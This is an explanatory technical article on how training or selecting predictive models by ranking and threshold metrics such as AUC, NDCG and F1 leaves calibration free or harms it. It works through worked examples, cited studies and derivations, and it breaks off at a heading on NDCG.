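# How training on ranking and threshold metrics costs models calibration and other unmeasured qualities

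## What ranking and threshold metrics measure and what they leave free

A predictive model gives each case a numerical score. The case may be a patient with a suspected tumour, an advertisement that a user might click, or a web page that might answer a query. Some people only sort cases by score, or compare the score with a cut-off to decide what to do. Others read the score as a probability and need the model to be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 20% of the cases given a score of 20% should turn out positive.

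The most popular metrics for comparing models are ranking metrics, which depend only on the order of the scores, and threshold metrics, which depend only on the yes-or-no decisions made by comparing scores with a cut-off. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to record the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, was the most common metric at two of them, and AUC, a ranking metric, was the most common at the third, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers reported the Brier score and fewer than 5% reported the log loss, the two standard measures that test probabilities. A developer who trains a model on a ranking or threshold metric, or picks the model that does best on it, often ends up with scores that are unreliable as probabilities. Other qualities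 the metric doesn't measure can also decline, such as the variety of a recommended list, performance on rare cases, or robustness to altered inputs.

### The order of the scores: AUC and NDCG

AUC is short for "area under the ROC curve". The curve plots the share of positive cases a model catches against its share of false alarms as the cut-off moves. The area also has a simpler reading, as the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. In a sample with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the estimate that Yang and Ying (2022) give in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* is a count of pairs:

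AUC = (positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher) / (n₊ × n₋)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that scores every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1. *A Modified AUC for Training Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Namdar, Haider and Khalvati (2020), gives an example with two negatives scored 0.40 and 0.55 and one positive scored 0.45. One of the two positive-negative pairs is in the right order, so the AUC is 1/2. A tied pair usually counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

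NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures a ranked list, such as a page of search results, in which each item has a grade of relevance. The definition in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), takes the grades y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on in the order in which the model lists the items. It divides each by a logarithm that grows with the position, so that relevance near the top earns most:

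DCG = y₁/log₂2 + y₂/log₂3 + y₃/log₂4 + …

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

If a ranker puts a page with grade 1 first, a page with grade 2 second and a page with grade 0 third, the DCG is 1 + 2/1.585 = 2.26. The ideal order has a DCG of 2 + 1/1.585 = 2.63, so the NDCG is 2.26/2.63 = 0.86.

AUC and NDCG depend only on how scores compare with one another. Let h be any strictly increasing function, and replace every score s with h(s). Then s₁ > s₀ exactly when h(s₁) > h(s₀), so every pair and every ranked list keeps its order, and AUC and NDCG do not change. The function must be strictly increasing because, as *proxymate* (2026) notes in its version of the proof, a function with flat stretches turns distinct scores into ties, and the AUC then depends on how one counts ties.

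A model's probabilities can be very wrong without lowering its AUC, as long as they keep cases in the same order. Namdar and colleagues observe that scoring a positive case at 0.0002 and a negative case at 0.0001 yields a perfect AUC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its estimates were divided by 100, its AUC would stay at 0.91, but a clinician who trusted them would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

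### The side of the cut-off: F1 and Dice

Once a cut-off turns scores into decisions, every case is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN) or a true negative. F1 combines precision, the share of positive decisions that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds. It is their harmonic mean, and in counts it comes to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

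In a study of 894 women, ADNEX with a cut-off of 10% produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives and 20 false negatives. Its F1 was therefore (2 × 414) / (2 × 414 + 164 + 20), or 0.82. Researchers call the same formula Dice when they apply it to the pixels of an image, such as those a model marks as tumour.

F1 treats a woman with an estimate of 11% the same as a woman with one of 99% if both estimates are above the cut-off. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) notes that swapping the scores above the best cut-off among themselves doesn't change F1, so F1 doesn't even fix the order of scores within each side of the cut-off. An increasing transformation of the scores can change F1 if the cut-off stays where it was, because some scores may cross it. If the developer moves the cut-off along with the scores, F1 stays the same.

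*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a model's probabilities are calibrated, the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach, so it never exceeds 0.5. This cut-off depends on how hard the whole batch of cases is, but not on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is.

### Four patients in the right order with the wrong risks

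Suppose four patients have the following true risks of a disease, and a model gives them the scores beside them.

| Patient | True risk | Score | Treat above 20%, by true risk | Treat above 20%, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.60 | no | yes |
| B | 0.05 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | no | yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.95 | yes | yes |

The predictions rank the four people in the same order as their true risks, so the AUC is the same for both, whichever of them fall ill. But the mean prediction is 0.76, while the mean true risk is 0.12, and following the rule means treating all four people instead of one.

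To measure the harm, suppose each patient stands for 1,000 people with the same risk. Of these 4,000 people, 470 have the disease. A doctor who acts on the true risks treats only group D, of whom 300 are ill and 700 are not. A doctor who acts on the scores treats everyone, including 3,530 people who are not ill. A 20% cut-off implies that four needless treatments are acceptable for one needed treatment, so each needless treatment counts a quarter as much as a needed one. Net benefit, the measure Van Calster and colleagues recommend for such decisions, is the number of needed treatments minus the weighted number of needless ones, divided by the number of people. It is (300 − 700/4)/4000 = 0.031 for the true risks and (470 − 3530/4)/4000 = −0.103 for the scores. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, so acting on the model's scores is worse here than treating nobody, even though the model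 ranks the patients perfectly.

### Which uses need a probability

Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. Flores and colleagues separate decisions that share a fixed quota from decisions that stand alone. A hospital with ten free intensive-care beds can give them to the ten patients with the highest scores, and a search engine only has to put its results in order. A ranking metric is right for these uses. A treatment decision stands alone, because each patient's risk has to be compared with a cut-off based on the treatment's benefits and harms. With ADNEX, the usual cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, but only if patients given a 10% risk really have a 10% risk.

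Ad auctions need probabilities too, because the system multiplies the chance of a click by the advertiser's bid. Say ad A has a click probability of 5% and a bid of $1, and ad B has 2% and $3. Showing A is worth 5 cents and showing B is worth 6 cents, so B should win. If a model scores them 0.50 and 0.10, it ranks the click probabilities correctly, but the system values A at 50 cents and B at 30 cents and shows the wrong ad. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) lists badly ordered ads, lost revenue and wrong prices as the consequences of miscalibration in such a system.

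Probabilities also matter when someone combines a score with other evidence. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who weighs a model's output against an examination and needs to know how confident the model is. At Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, engineers wanted to mix paid and ordinary offers in one list. Their ranker's scores could be compared only within a single listing, so Bajger, Dusek and colleagues first had to convert them into click probabilities (*MLPlatt*, 2026).

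### Measures that test probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is best when the model states the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome, with 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. If the true probability is q, its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only at p = q. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, is also lowest on average only at p = q, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Flores and colleagues restate an old result that the Brier score is the average loss from acting on a forecast when every ratio between the losses from the two kinds of error is equally likely. Log loss gives more weight to extreme ratios. Both scores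 therefore suit cases where nobody yet knows the cut-off.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. One sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each, and averages the gaps with each bin's share of the cases as its weight:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − mean prediction|

The table below shows how the measures differ for the 4,000 patients. The last row is for a forecaster who knows nothing about individual patients and gives everyone the base rate, 0.1175.

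| Forecast | AUC | ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.77 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Inflated scores | 0.77 | 0.645 | 0.510 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.104 |

The first and second rows have the same AUC, and the first and third have the same ECE. Only the Brier score ranks the true risks, in the first row, ahead of both alternatives. It does so because, like any proper scoring rule, it adds calibration error to refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. For the inflated scores, calibration error is 0.418 and refinement error is 0.092.

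On a finite sample, the constant forecast can even get a lower ECE than the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always states 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. One who states the exact probabilities gets an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3, because nearly every prediction is unique and is therefore compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1. This also happens in practice. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on a measure closely related to ECE, and the one that always predicts the class frequency had the best average rank. A low ECE therefore means little unless a proper scoring rule or an AUC is reported with it.

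### Surrogate losses

Developers can't train a neural network directly on AUC, NDCG or F1. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers a loss. A small enough step doesn't change the order of any two cases or move any case across the cut-off, so the metric stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the metric. For AUC, Yang and Ying list eleven, all functions of the difference between a negative's score and a positive's. The logistic version is log(1 + exp(s₋ − s₊)), which is close to zero when the positive scores well above the negative and grows steadily as the positive's score falls relative to the negative's. With unlimited data, minimising the logistic loss also maximises AUC, but this is not true of the popular hinge loss, max(0, c + s₋ − s₊).

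Ranking researchers classify losses by how many items each takes at once. A pointwise loss, such as log loss, takes one item and its label, a pairwise loss takes two items, and a listwise loss takes the whole list for a query. The pairwise losses for AUC depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged, and training does not fix the overall level of the scores. Ranking metrics are invariant to any transformation that preserves the order, but the losses are not always. Doubling every score preserves the order but lowers the logistic loss of each correctly ordered pair, so training can keep pushing scores apart long after the order is right. Bajger and colleagues therefore overstate the invariance when they extend it to the common pairwise and listwise losses.

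### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Post-hoc calibration leaves the finished model alone and fits a map from its scores to probabilities, on cases that played no part in training. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

and chooses a and b to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. With a above zero the curve is strictly increasing, so AUC and NDCG survive intact. Temperature scaling, a simpler relative, only rescales the scores by one number.

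Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. With the cases in order of score, it finds the non-decreasing sequence of values closest to the outcomes in squared error. Wherever an outcome breaks the upward order, it averages neighbours, so outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, ½, ½, 1. With 1,000 outcomes in each of the four patient groups, it would restore calibration by mapping 0.60 to about 0.02, 0.70 to about 0.05, and so on. With few outcomes it overfits. Menon and colleagues mention that if the highest-scoring case is a positive, every later case with a higher score receives a probability of 1.

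Such maps vary in how well they work. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. For yes-or-no outcomes, the three best methods on average all applied a logistic curve to the logarithms of the model's probabilities, and plain isotonic regression did worse than a smoother variant. Manokhin and Grønhaug's results are less encouraging. Platt scaling lowered log loss in only 49.8% of instances, and isotonic regression raised it slightly on average. The strongest models often got worse, perhaps partly because holding back cases for calibration left fewer for training.

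Calibration depends on the population being scored as well as on the score. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ad-relevance score at Microsoft had an ECE under 2 percentage points where the model produced it and about 8 points just before the auction. The error rose without any change to the model, because filters in between had removed ads using information beyond the score, and the remaining ads were less relevant than their scores implied. A new isotonic map fitted on the remaining ads cut the error before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other.

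### Left free or traded away

A metric leaves a quality free if its value does not depend on that quality, and trades the quality away if improving the metric requires less of it. AUC leaves calibration free. Menon and colleagues note that any strictly increasing function of the true probability, including the true probability itself, ranks as well as possible. A model can therefore have both the best possible AUC and perfect calibration, but maximising AUC does nothing to calibrate it.

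F1 can reward false probabilities when the cut-off is fixed. For the 4,000 patients described earlier, every true risk is below 0.5, a common default cut-off, so a perfectly calibrated model finds no one and its F1 is 0. A model that overstates group D's risk as 0.60 and leaves the others unchanged finds 300 of the 470 ill patients, with 700 false alarms, and its F1 is 600/1470, or 0.41. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 0.2, the calibrated model also reaches 0.41, and calibration no longer lowers F1. The effect of a metric on calibration and other qualities therefore depends partly on what the developer holds fixed, such as the cut-off.

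Van Calster and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a measure semi-proper if the true probabilities reach its best expected value but other predictions can match them, and improper if other predictions can do better. AUC is semi-proper, and F1 is improper at most cut-offs a clinician would use. In their data, 23% more tumours were malignant than ADNEX predicted, so they corrected its risks with a logistic map. Every strictly proper measure improved, but nearly all the summary measures of classification at the 10% cut-off, including F1, became markedly worse. The theorem of Lipton and colleagues explains the fall in F1. With a best F1 of at least 0.82, the ideal cut-off for calibrated risks is at least 0.41, so a model that understates the risks has an advantage at 10%.

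### Training on a metric and selecting by it

A developer can also use a metric only to choose among finished models. Flores and colleagues describe it as common practice to train on log loss and then choose the final model using a metric with a fixed cut-off. Selection should do less damage than training, because it picks from a limited number of candidates already trained on another loss, while training on a surrogate for the metric can move every parameter for as long as the loss keeps falling.

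*CalArena* offers some indirect evidence on whether selecting models by AUC harms their calibration. For its yes-or-no problems on tabular data, Berta and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best AUC on validation data. Among the classical models, such as logistic regression and decision-tree ensembles, no post-hoc method consistently improved on the raw probabilities, so selection by AUC had apparently done little harm. However, the benchmark has no matching set of models chosen by log loss, so the comparison is incomplete. Its image classifiers gained a great deal from recalibration, even though developers normally train such networks on log loss. Poor calibration evidently has causes other than partial metrics, including overfitting.

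Choosing a model by a criterion that ignores calibration can even be an advantage. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that the two parts of the log loss, calibration error and refinement error, reach their lowest points at different times during training. Stopping when the total is lowest therefore minimizes neither. They instead stopped when refinement error alone was lowest, then recalibrated with temperature scaling, and obtained a lower final loss across several kinds of model and data.

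## AUC: drug-activity models and the recovery of probabilities from a ranking

Chemists looking for a new drug use models to predict which compounds will act on a given protein. A ranking is enough to pick the 100 most promising compounds, but deciding whether a compound is worth an expensive experiment requires an estimate of the probability that it is active. *Achieving Well-Informed Decision-Making in Drug Discovery* (Friesacher, Mervin et al., 2024) tested how these probabilities change with the metric used to select the model.

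### Selecting drug-activity models by AUC

The data came from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their biological effects, and covered three proteins: CYP3A4, a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs (7,619 results); MAO-A, an enzyme that breaks down neurotransmitters (2,917); and hERG, a channel in heart cells that some drugs dangerously block (9,558). About a quarter of the compounds in each of the CYP3A4 and MAO-A datasets are active, compared with 8% in the hERG dataset, for which the researchers set a stricter threshold. They grouped compounds by chemical similarity and kept each group together when they split the data, so the test compounds differed from the training compounds, as new compounds do in practice.

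For each protein, Friesacher and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer under many combinations of layer size, learning rate and other settings. They then picked the combination that did best on validation data by each of four metrics separately: accuracy, AUC, log loss and a variant of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of cases. They describe a single training procedure for all the networks but don't name the training loss, which is normally log loss for networks of this kind. The experiment therefore measures the effect of selecting models by AUC, not the effect of training on it.

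The table gives the results on test compounds, averaged over ten networks for each choice.

| Selected by | CYP3A4 ECE | CYP3A4 AUC | MAO-A ECE | MAO-A AUC | hERG ECE | hERG AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.149 | 0.780 | 0.221 | 0.708 | 0.103 | 0.693 |
| AUC | 0.180 | 0.768 | 0.238 | 0.695 | 0.076 | 0.761 |
| Log loss | 0.070 | 0.798 | 0.170 | 0.722 | 0.029 | 0.806 |
| Calibration error | 0.068 | 0.787 | 0.100 | 0.746 | 0.033 | 0.774 |

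For CYP3A4, selection by AUC gave an ECE more than twice as high as selection by log loss. For all three proteins, the networks selected by AUC also had a lower AUC on the test compounds than those selected by log loss. Their Brier scores were 0.195 for CYP3A4, 0.252 for MAO-A and 0.079 for hERG. Predicting the overall share of active compounds for every compound would give better scores of about 0.189, 0.192 and 0.073, assuming that share is the same in the test data as in the full datasets.

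Friesacher and colleagues suggest that selection by log loss or calibration error reduces overfitting. An overfitted network tends to give extreme scores, which raise its log loss when they are wrong but need not lower its AUC, so it can have the best validation AUC and then do badly on unfamiliar compounds. Their results from averaging networks fit this explanation. With the settings selected by AUC, averaging the outputs of 50 networks raised the test AUC from 0.768 to 0.796 for CYP3A4, from 0.695 to 0.719 for MAO-A and from 0.761 to 0.809 for hERG. Averaging did almost nothing for the settings selected by log loss, and the difference in AUC between the two selection methods nearly disappeared. Since averaging cancels random differences between networks, selection by AUC had apparently favoured settings under which single networks were erratic.

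Platt scaling removed most of the miscalibration. It lowered the ECE of the networks selected by AUC from 0.180 to 0.042 for CYP3A4, from 0.238 to 0.057 for MAO-A and from 0.076 to 0.010 for hERG. It could not correct errors in the ranking, so for CYP3A4 these networks still had a Brier score of 0.159 after scaling, against 0.147 for networks selected by log loss and also scaled. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues got good results in their early-stopping experiments by selecting for refinement and recalibrating afterwards, but that approach gave no benefit here with AUC as the selection metric.

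The evidence is narrow, however. Selecting by each metric gave one combination of settings per protein, and the ten repeats measure how much networks with those settings vary. They don't measure how often selecting on another split of the data would have given better or worse settings.

### Random forests that went both ways

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. In *From Uncertainty to Precision*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) tuned two kinds of forest to predict which of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan would default. They varied the number of trees, the number of variables considered at each split, and the minimum number of customers at the end of a branch. For each combination, they plotted AUC against a calibration error based on a smoothed curve of observed frequencies.

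In the classification forests, settings with higher AUC had worse calibration on test data. In the regression forests, they generally had better calibration, although the researchers advise against the very highest AUC because of overfitting.

The two forests use the same kind of tree but compute scores differently. In a classification forest, each tree votes yes or no, and the score is the share of yes votes. In a regression forest, each tree gives the share of defaulters in the group where the customer lands, and the score is the average of these shares. A customer who lands in a group with 60% defaulters in every tree gets a score of 1 from the classification forest and 0.6 from the regression forest. Voting pushes scores further toward 0 or 1 the more the trees agree. This may explain part of the difference, though the study doesn't test it.

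Fernandes Machado and colleagues plot the pattern but give no table of numbers. They also added synthetic defaulters to the data before splitting it, so some test cases may closely resemble training cases. This also rebalanced the test data, so the results don't show how well calibrated the models would be for the real population, where 22% default. Despite these limitations, the results are a counterexample to any general rule that tuning for AUC harms calibration.

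### What the pairwise logistic loss preserves

Developers select models by AUC but train them on a surrogate loss, which can depend on more than the order of the scores. The pairwise logistic loss, log(1 + exp(s₋ − s₊)), is a clear example because it also depends on the size of the difference between a positive's score, s₊, and a negative's score, s₋.

Take two cases with true probabilities q and q′. The loss uses them as a pair only if one turns out positive and the other negative. Given that this happens, the probability that the first case is the positive one is

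r = q(1 − q′) / [q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q)]

This formula appears in Agarwal (2018), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*. Dividing r by 1 − r and taking the logarithm gives

log(r/(1 − r)) = log(q/(1 − q)) − log(q′/(1 − q′))

The log-odds of q are log(q/(1 − q)), so the log-odds for the pair are the difference between the log-odds of the two cases.

Now let d be the first case's score minus the second's. The expected loss on the pair is

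r·log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − r)·log(1 + exp(d))

This is the log loss of a forecaster who gives the first case a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d)) of being the positive one. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when that probability equals r, which means that d equals the difference between the two log-odds. If every case's score is its log-odds plus the same constant c, all pairs have the right difference at once:

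s(x) = log(q(x)/(1 − q(x))) + c

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the pairwise logistic loss gives scores equal to the true log-odds plus a constant. Any increasing function of the true probability maximises AUC, but this loss also determines the differences between scores.

The constant is unknown because the loss doesn't use the base rate. Every pair contains one positive and one negative, however rare positives are. If each negative appeared ten times in the data instead of once, the average loss over pairs would stay the same, but the odds of being positive would fall by a factor of ten. Uematsu and Lee show in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking* that, for a broad class of convex pairwise losses, the best scores order cases by the likelihood ratio, which is how common a case's features are among positives divided by how common they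 are among negatives. The logarithm of this ratio differs from the log-odds only by a constant that depends on the base rate.

Adding one constant to every score is then enough to recover the probabilities. The four patients in the earlier example have true risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. If ideal training gives the last patient a score of 0, the others get −3.04, −2.10 and −1.35. Read as log-odds, these scores give risks of 0.05, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.50, which average 0.22 instead of the true 0.12. Adding −0.85 to every score brings the average down to the base rate and restores all four risks exactly. This is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1. If the training pairs come only from within a search query, each query has its own unknown constant, and a single correction no longer works.

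Other losses preserve the probabilities in a different form. By the same argument, minimizing the exponential loss, exp(s₋ − s₊), gives scores equal to half the log-odds plus a constant, so Platt scaling has to double the scores as well as shift them.

### What hinge losses, wrong models and small samples lose

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 + s₋ − s₊), doesn't preserve these distances. Its expected value on a pair is lowest when the case more likely to be positive scores exactly 1 higher, however much more likely it is. Three scores cannot all be 1 apart, so no set of scores is best for every pair, and the scores that minimise the overall expected loss can include ties between cases with different probabilities.

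Suppose three groups of equal size have risks of 30%, 25% and 10%. The average hinge loss is lowest when the first two groups have the same score and the third scores 1 lower. That gives an AUC of 0.615, compared with 0.631 for the correct order. Post-hoc calibration of these scores could at best assign 27.5% to both tied groups.

Gao and Zhou's *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) gives a sufficient condition for minimizing a loss to lead to the best AUC. As *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) restates it, the condition is that the loss is a convex, differentiable and non-increasing function of the score difference, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic and exponential losses meet this condition. The ordinary hinge loss does not, because it has a corner, but Gao and Zhou derive modified hinge losses that work.

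Even the logistic loss gives the log-odds only if the model can represent them. A linear model, for instance, computes a weighted sum of a case's features. If the true probability is an increasing function of such a sum, the model can still rank cases correctly, and a flexible calibration map can recover the function. If the relationship is more complicated, Menon and colleagues note that the best linear ranker and the best linear predictor of probabilities may be different models. A developer who trains for AUC may then get weights that no post-hoc map can turn into the best available probabilities.

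Limited data can also make the scores overconfident. The derivation assumes that similar cases sometimes turn out positive and sometimes negative, which leaves some pairs in the wrong order and stops the scores from spreading too far apart. A large network can memorise a small training set and rank every positive above every negative. With no wrong pairs left, training can keep stretching the scores. Having many pairs does not prevent this. The CYP3A4 data contain about 11 million pairs of an active and an inactive compound, but all of them come from the same 7,619 compounds.

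Log loss has the same weakness, since it also rewards ever larger scores once a network separates the classes. It can also give biased probabilities in small samples, and Menon and colleagues point out that the bias in logistic regression depends on how unbalanced the classes are. Small samples therefore make both kinds of training less reliable, and the theory doesn't establish which they affect more.

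### Recovering probabilities with isotonic regression

Menon and colleagues proposed training a model on a ranking loss and then applying isotonic regression. They justified this with a short theorem showing that if a model ranks as well as possible and is calibrated, its scores equal the true probabilities.

An optimal ranker's scores are a strictly increasing function of the true probability, so all cases with the same score s share one true probability q, and the observed frequency among them is q. If the scores are also calibrated, this frequency equals s, so s = q. Both conditions are necessary, because a forecast that gives every case the base rate is calibrated but does not rank the cases, while the four patients' inflated scores rank perfectly but are not calibrated. With enough data, isotonic regression calibrates scores without changing their order, so it can recover the true probabilities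 from an optimal ranking.

For imperfect rankers, Menon and colleagues give a bound. If a model has an AUC of A on a sample in which a share π of cases is positive, they conclude that isotonic regression reduces the mean squared error on that sample to at most

½ √(π(1 − π)(1 − A))

This bound is too low. For six cases whose outcomes, from lowest score to highest, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the AUC is 6/9 and the formula gives 0.144. Isotonic regression turns the scores into 0, ½, ½, ½, ½, 1, which have a mean squared error of 0.167. The proof assumes that the error is largest when all the misplaced positives are grouped together below all the misplaced negatives, but it can be larger when the same number of wrongly ordered pairs involves more cases.

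The bound does hold with √2 in place of ½. Suppose isotonic regression assigns probabilities r and r′ to two cases, with r no larger than r′. Among pairs with these values, the first case is positive and the second negative with frequency r(1 − r′), which is at least r(1 − r) × r′(1 − r′). The mean squared error at a calibrated value r is r(1 − r), so averaging over all pairs shows that π(1 − π)(1 − A) is at least half the square of the overall mean squared error. The argument also requires that isotonic regression never lower AUC on the sample used to fit it. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove this in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* by showing that isotonic regression replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull, the lowest concave curve on or above it.

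Under the corrected bound, the squared error still goes to 0 as the AUC approaches 1, but the bound is weak. Predicting the base rate π for every case gives a squared error of π(1 − π). With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the bound improves on this only if the AUC is above 0.875, and with rarer positives the AUC has to be even higher.

### Ranking loss against logistic regression

In experiments, the method did about as well as logistic regression, or better. Menon and colleagues first simulated data in which the true probability was *a* on one side of a line and 1 − *a* on the other. Logistic regression assumes a smooth S-shaped curve, and its error rose sharply for intermediate values of *a*. Adding isotonic regression removed most of the error, and replacing log loss with a ranking loss in the first step improved the results slightly more.

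They then used three real datasets: follow-up errors on microbiology tests after patients left hospital, a charity's mailing campaign, and news texts in which only some of the positive examples had labels. They measured profit for the mailing campaign and mean squared error for the other two.

| Method | Hospital: error | Hospital: AUC | Mailing: profit | Mailing: AUC | Texts: error | Texts: AUC |
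|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0458 | 0.7066 | $13,338 | 0.6160 | 0.0579 | 0.9836 |
| Logistic regression, then isotonic | 0.0461 | 0.7066 | $12,862 | 0.6160 | 0.0423 | 0.9836 |
| Ranking loss, then isotonic | 0.0460 | 0.7081 | $13,671 | 0.6162 | 0.0419 | 0.9831 |

On the hospital data, plain logistic regression had the lowest error by a small margin, and adding isotonic regression raised its error slightly. On the texts, the new method reduced the error by 0.0160, but 0.0156 of this came from isotonic regression, which worked nearly as well on top of ordinary log loss. The remaining difference is much smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

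The mailing campaign is the strongest evidence for the ranking loss, which earned $333 more profit there than logistic regression. But this result comes from a single test set, and profit on it was erratic. Isotonic regression lowered the profit of logistic regression by $476 and raised that of linear regression by $664. Overall, training on a ranking loss did no visible damage to probabilities when followed by isotonic regression, but it hardly improved the ranking either, as the AUC columns show.

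### Isotonic regression at the extremes

Isotonic regression is least reliable at the two ends of the ranking. If the top compound in the sample is active, the method assigns it a probability of 1, and if the bottom compound is inactive, it gets a probability of 0. In drug discovery, chemists would test the top compounds first. If 80% of the compounds near the top are active, there is roughly an 80% chance that the top one in the sample is active and gets a probability of 1.

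Few new cases fall beyond the ends of a large calibration sample, so the effect on the Brier score is usually small. But a single negative case with a predicted probability of 1 makes the average log loss infinite. Berta, Bach and Jordan prevent this with Laplace smoothing, which adds imaginary cases of both classes to each group before taking its average. Adding one of each gives a top group of three positives a probability of 4/5 instead of 1. Platt scaling also avoids the problem, because its curve never reaches 0 or 1.

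### Why good probabilities imply a good ranking

The similar AUCs in Menon and colleagues' experiments have a theoretical explanation. Agarwal compares how far a model is from the best possible AUC with how far it is from the best possible log loss. If p is the base rate,

AUC shortfall ≤ √(excess log loss) / (√2 · p(1 − p))

The proof has two steps. First, if the predicted probabilities are off by a small amount on average, the model can only misorder cases whose true probabilities are close together, and these mistakes reduce AUC only slightly. The AUC shortfall is therefore at most the average error in the probabilities divided by p(1 − p). Second, if the excess log loss is low, the predicted probabilities must be close to the true ones. The same kind of bound holds for squared loss and several other losses.

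The bound is too loose to be of much use as a numerical guarantee. With a base rate of 25%, guaranteeing an AUC within 0.01 of the best would require an excess log loss below about 0.000007. The bound is even looser when positives are rare, because p(1 − p) is then small. But it does imply that training on log loss brings the AUC toward the best possible value as the data grow, if the model is flexible enough. Gao and Zhou prove a related result for the exponential loss. With unlimited data, the AdaBoost algorithm, which applies this loss to single cases, is equivalent to RankBoost, which applies it to pairs.

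No such bound holds in the other direction for raw scores, because a model can rank perfectly and still give arbitrarily wrong probabilities. Narasimhan and Agarwal show in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability* (2013) that a good ranker does yield a good probability model in a weaker sense, if its scores pass through a map that depends on the population and has to be estimated from data. A developer can therefore use a good probability model to rank without changing it, but needs a calibration sample to get good probabilities from a ranker, and a new sample whenever the population changes.

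### Networks trained directly on AUC

Few recent studies measure calibration in networks trained directly on an AUC loss. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. It proposes a training method and compares it on image datasets with many others, including a margin loss for AUC introduced in 2021. This loss is built from squared terms, so the result about log-odds does not apply to it.

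The comparison below is between that AUC loss and ordinary log loss, without post-hoc calibration. "Long-tailed" means some classes have far fewer training images than others.

| Dataset | ECE, AUC loss | ECE, log loss | Accuracy, AUC loss | Accuracy, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, two classes | 3.0% | 1.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 5.8% | 9.4% | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 17.3% | 7.3% | 31.2% | 64.6% |
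| TinyImageNet, long-tailed | 8.8% | 11.1% | 22.6% | 47.7% |

The AUC loss gave worse calibration on two datasets and better calibration on the other two. STL10 is the fairest test, because AUC is defined for two classes. On STL10, the network trained on the AUC loss had more than twice the calibration error and a lower AUC (0.989 against 0.994). On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, the AUC loss gave better calibration, accuracy and AUC.

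The two TinyImageNet results are weak evidence about calibration. On this 200-class dataset, the AUC loss produced less than half the accuracy of log loss, so training had evidently gone wrong in a more basic way. A network that is usually wrong can still have a low ECE if its confidence is also low. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also chose the version of each network with the best accuracy, so their numbers reflect both the training loss and selection by a threshold metric.

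## NDCG: search-ad rankers whose scores drift

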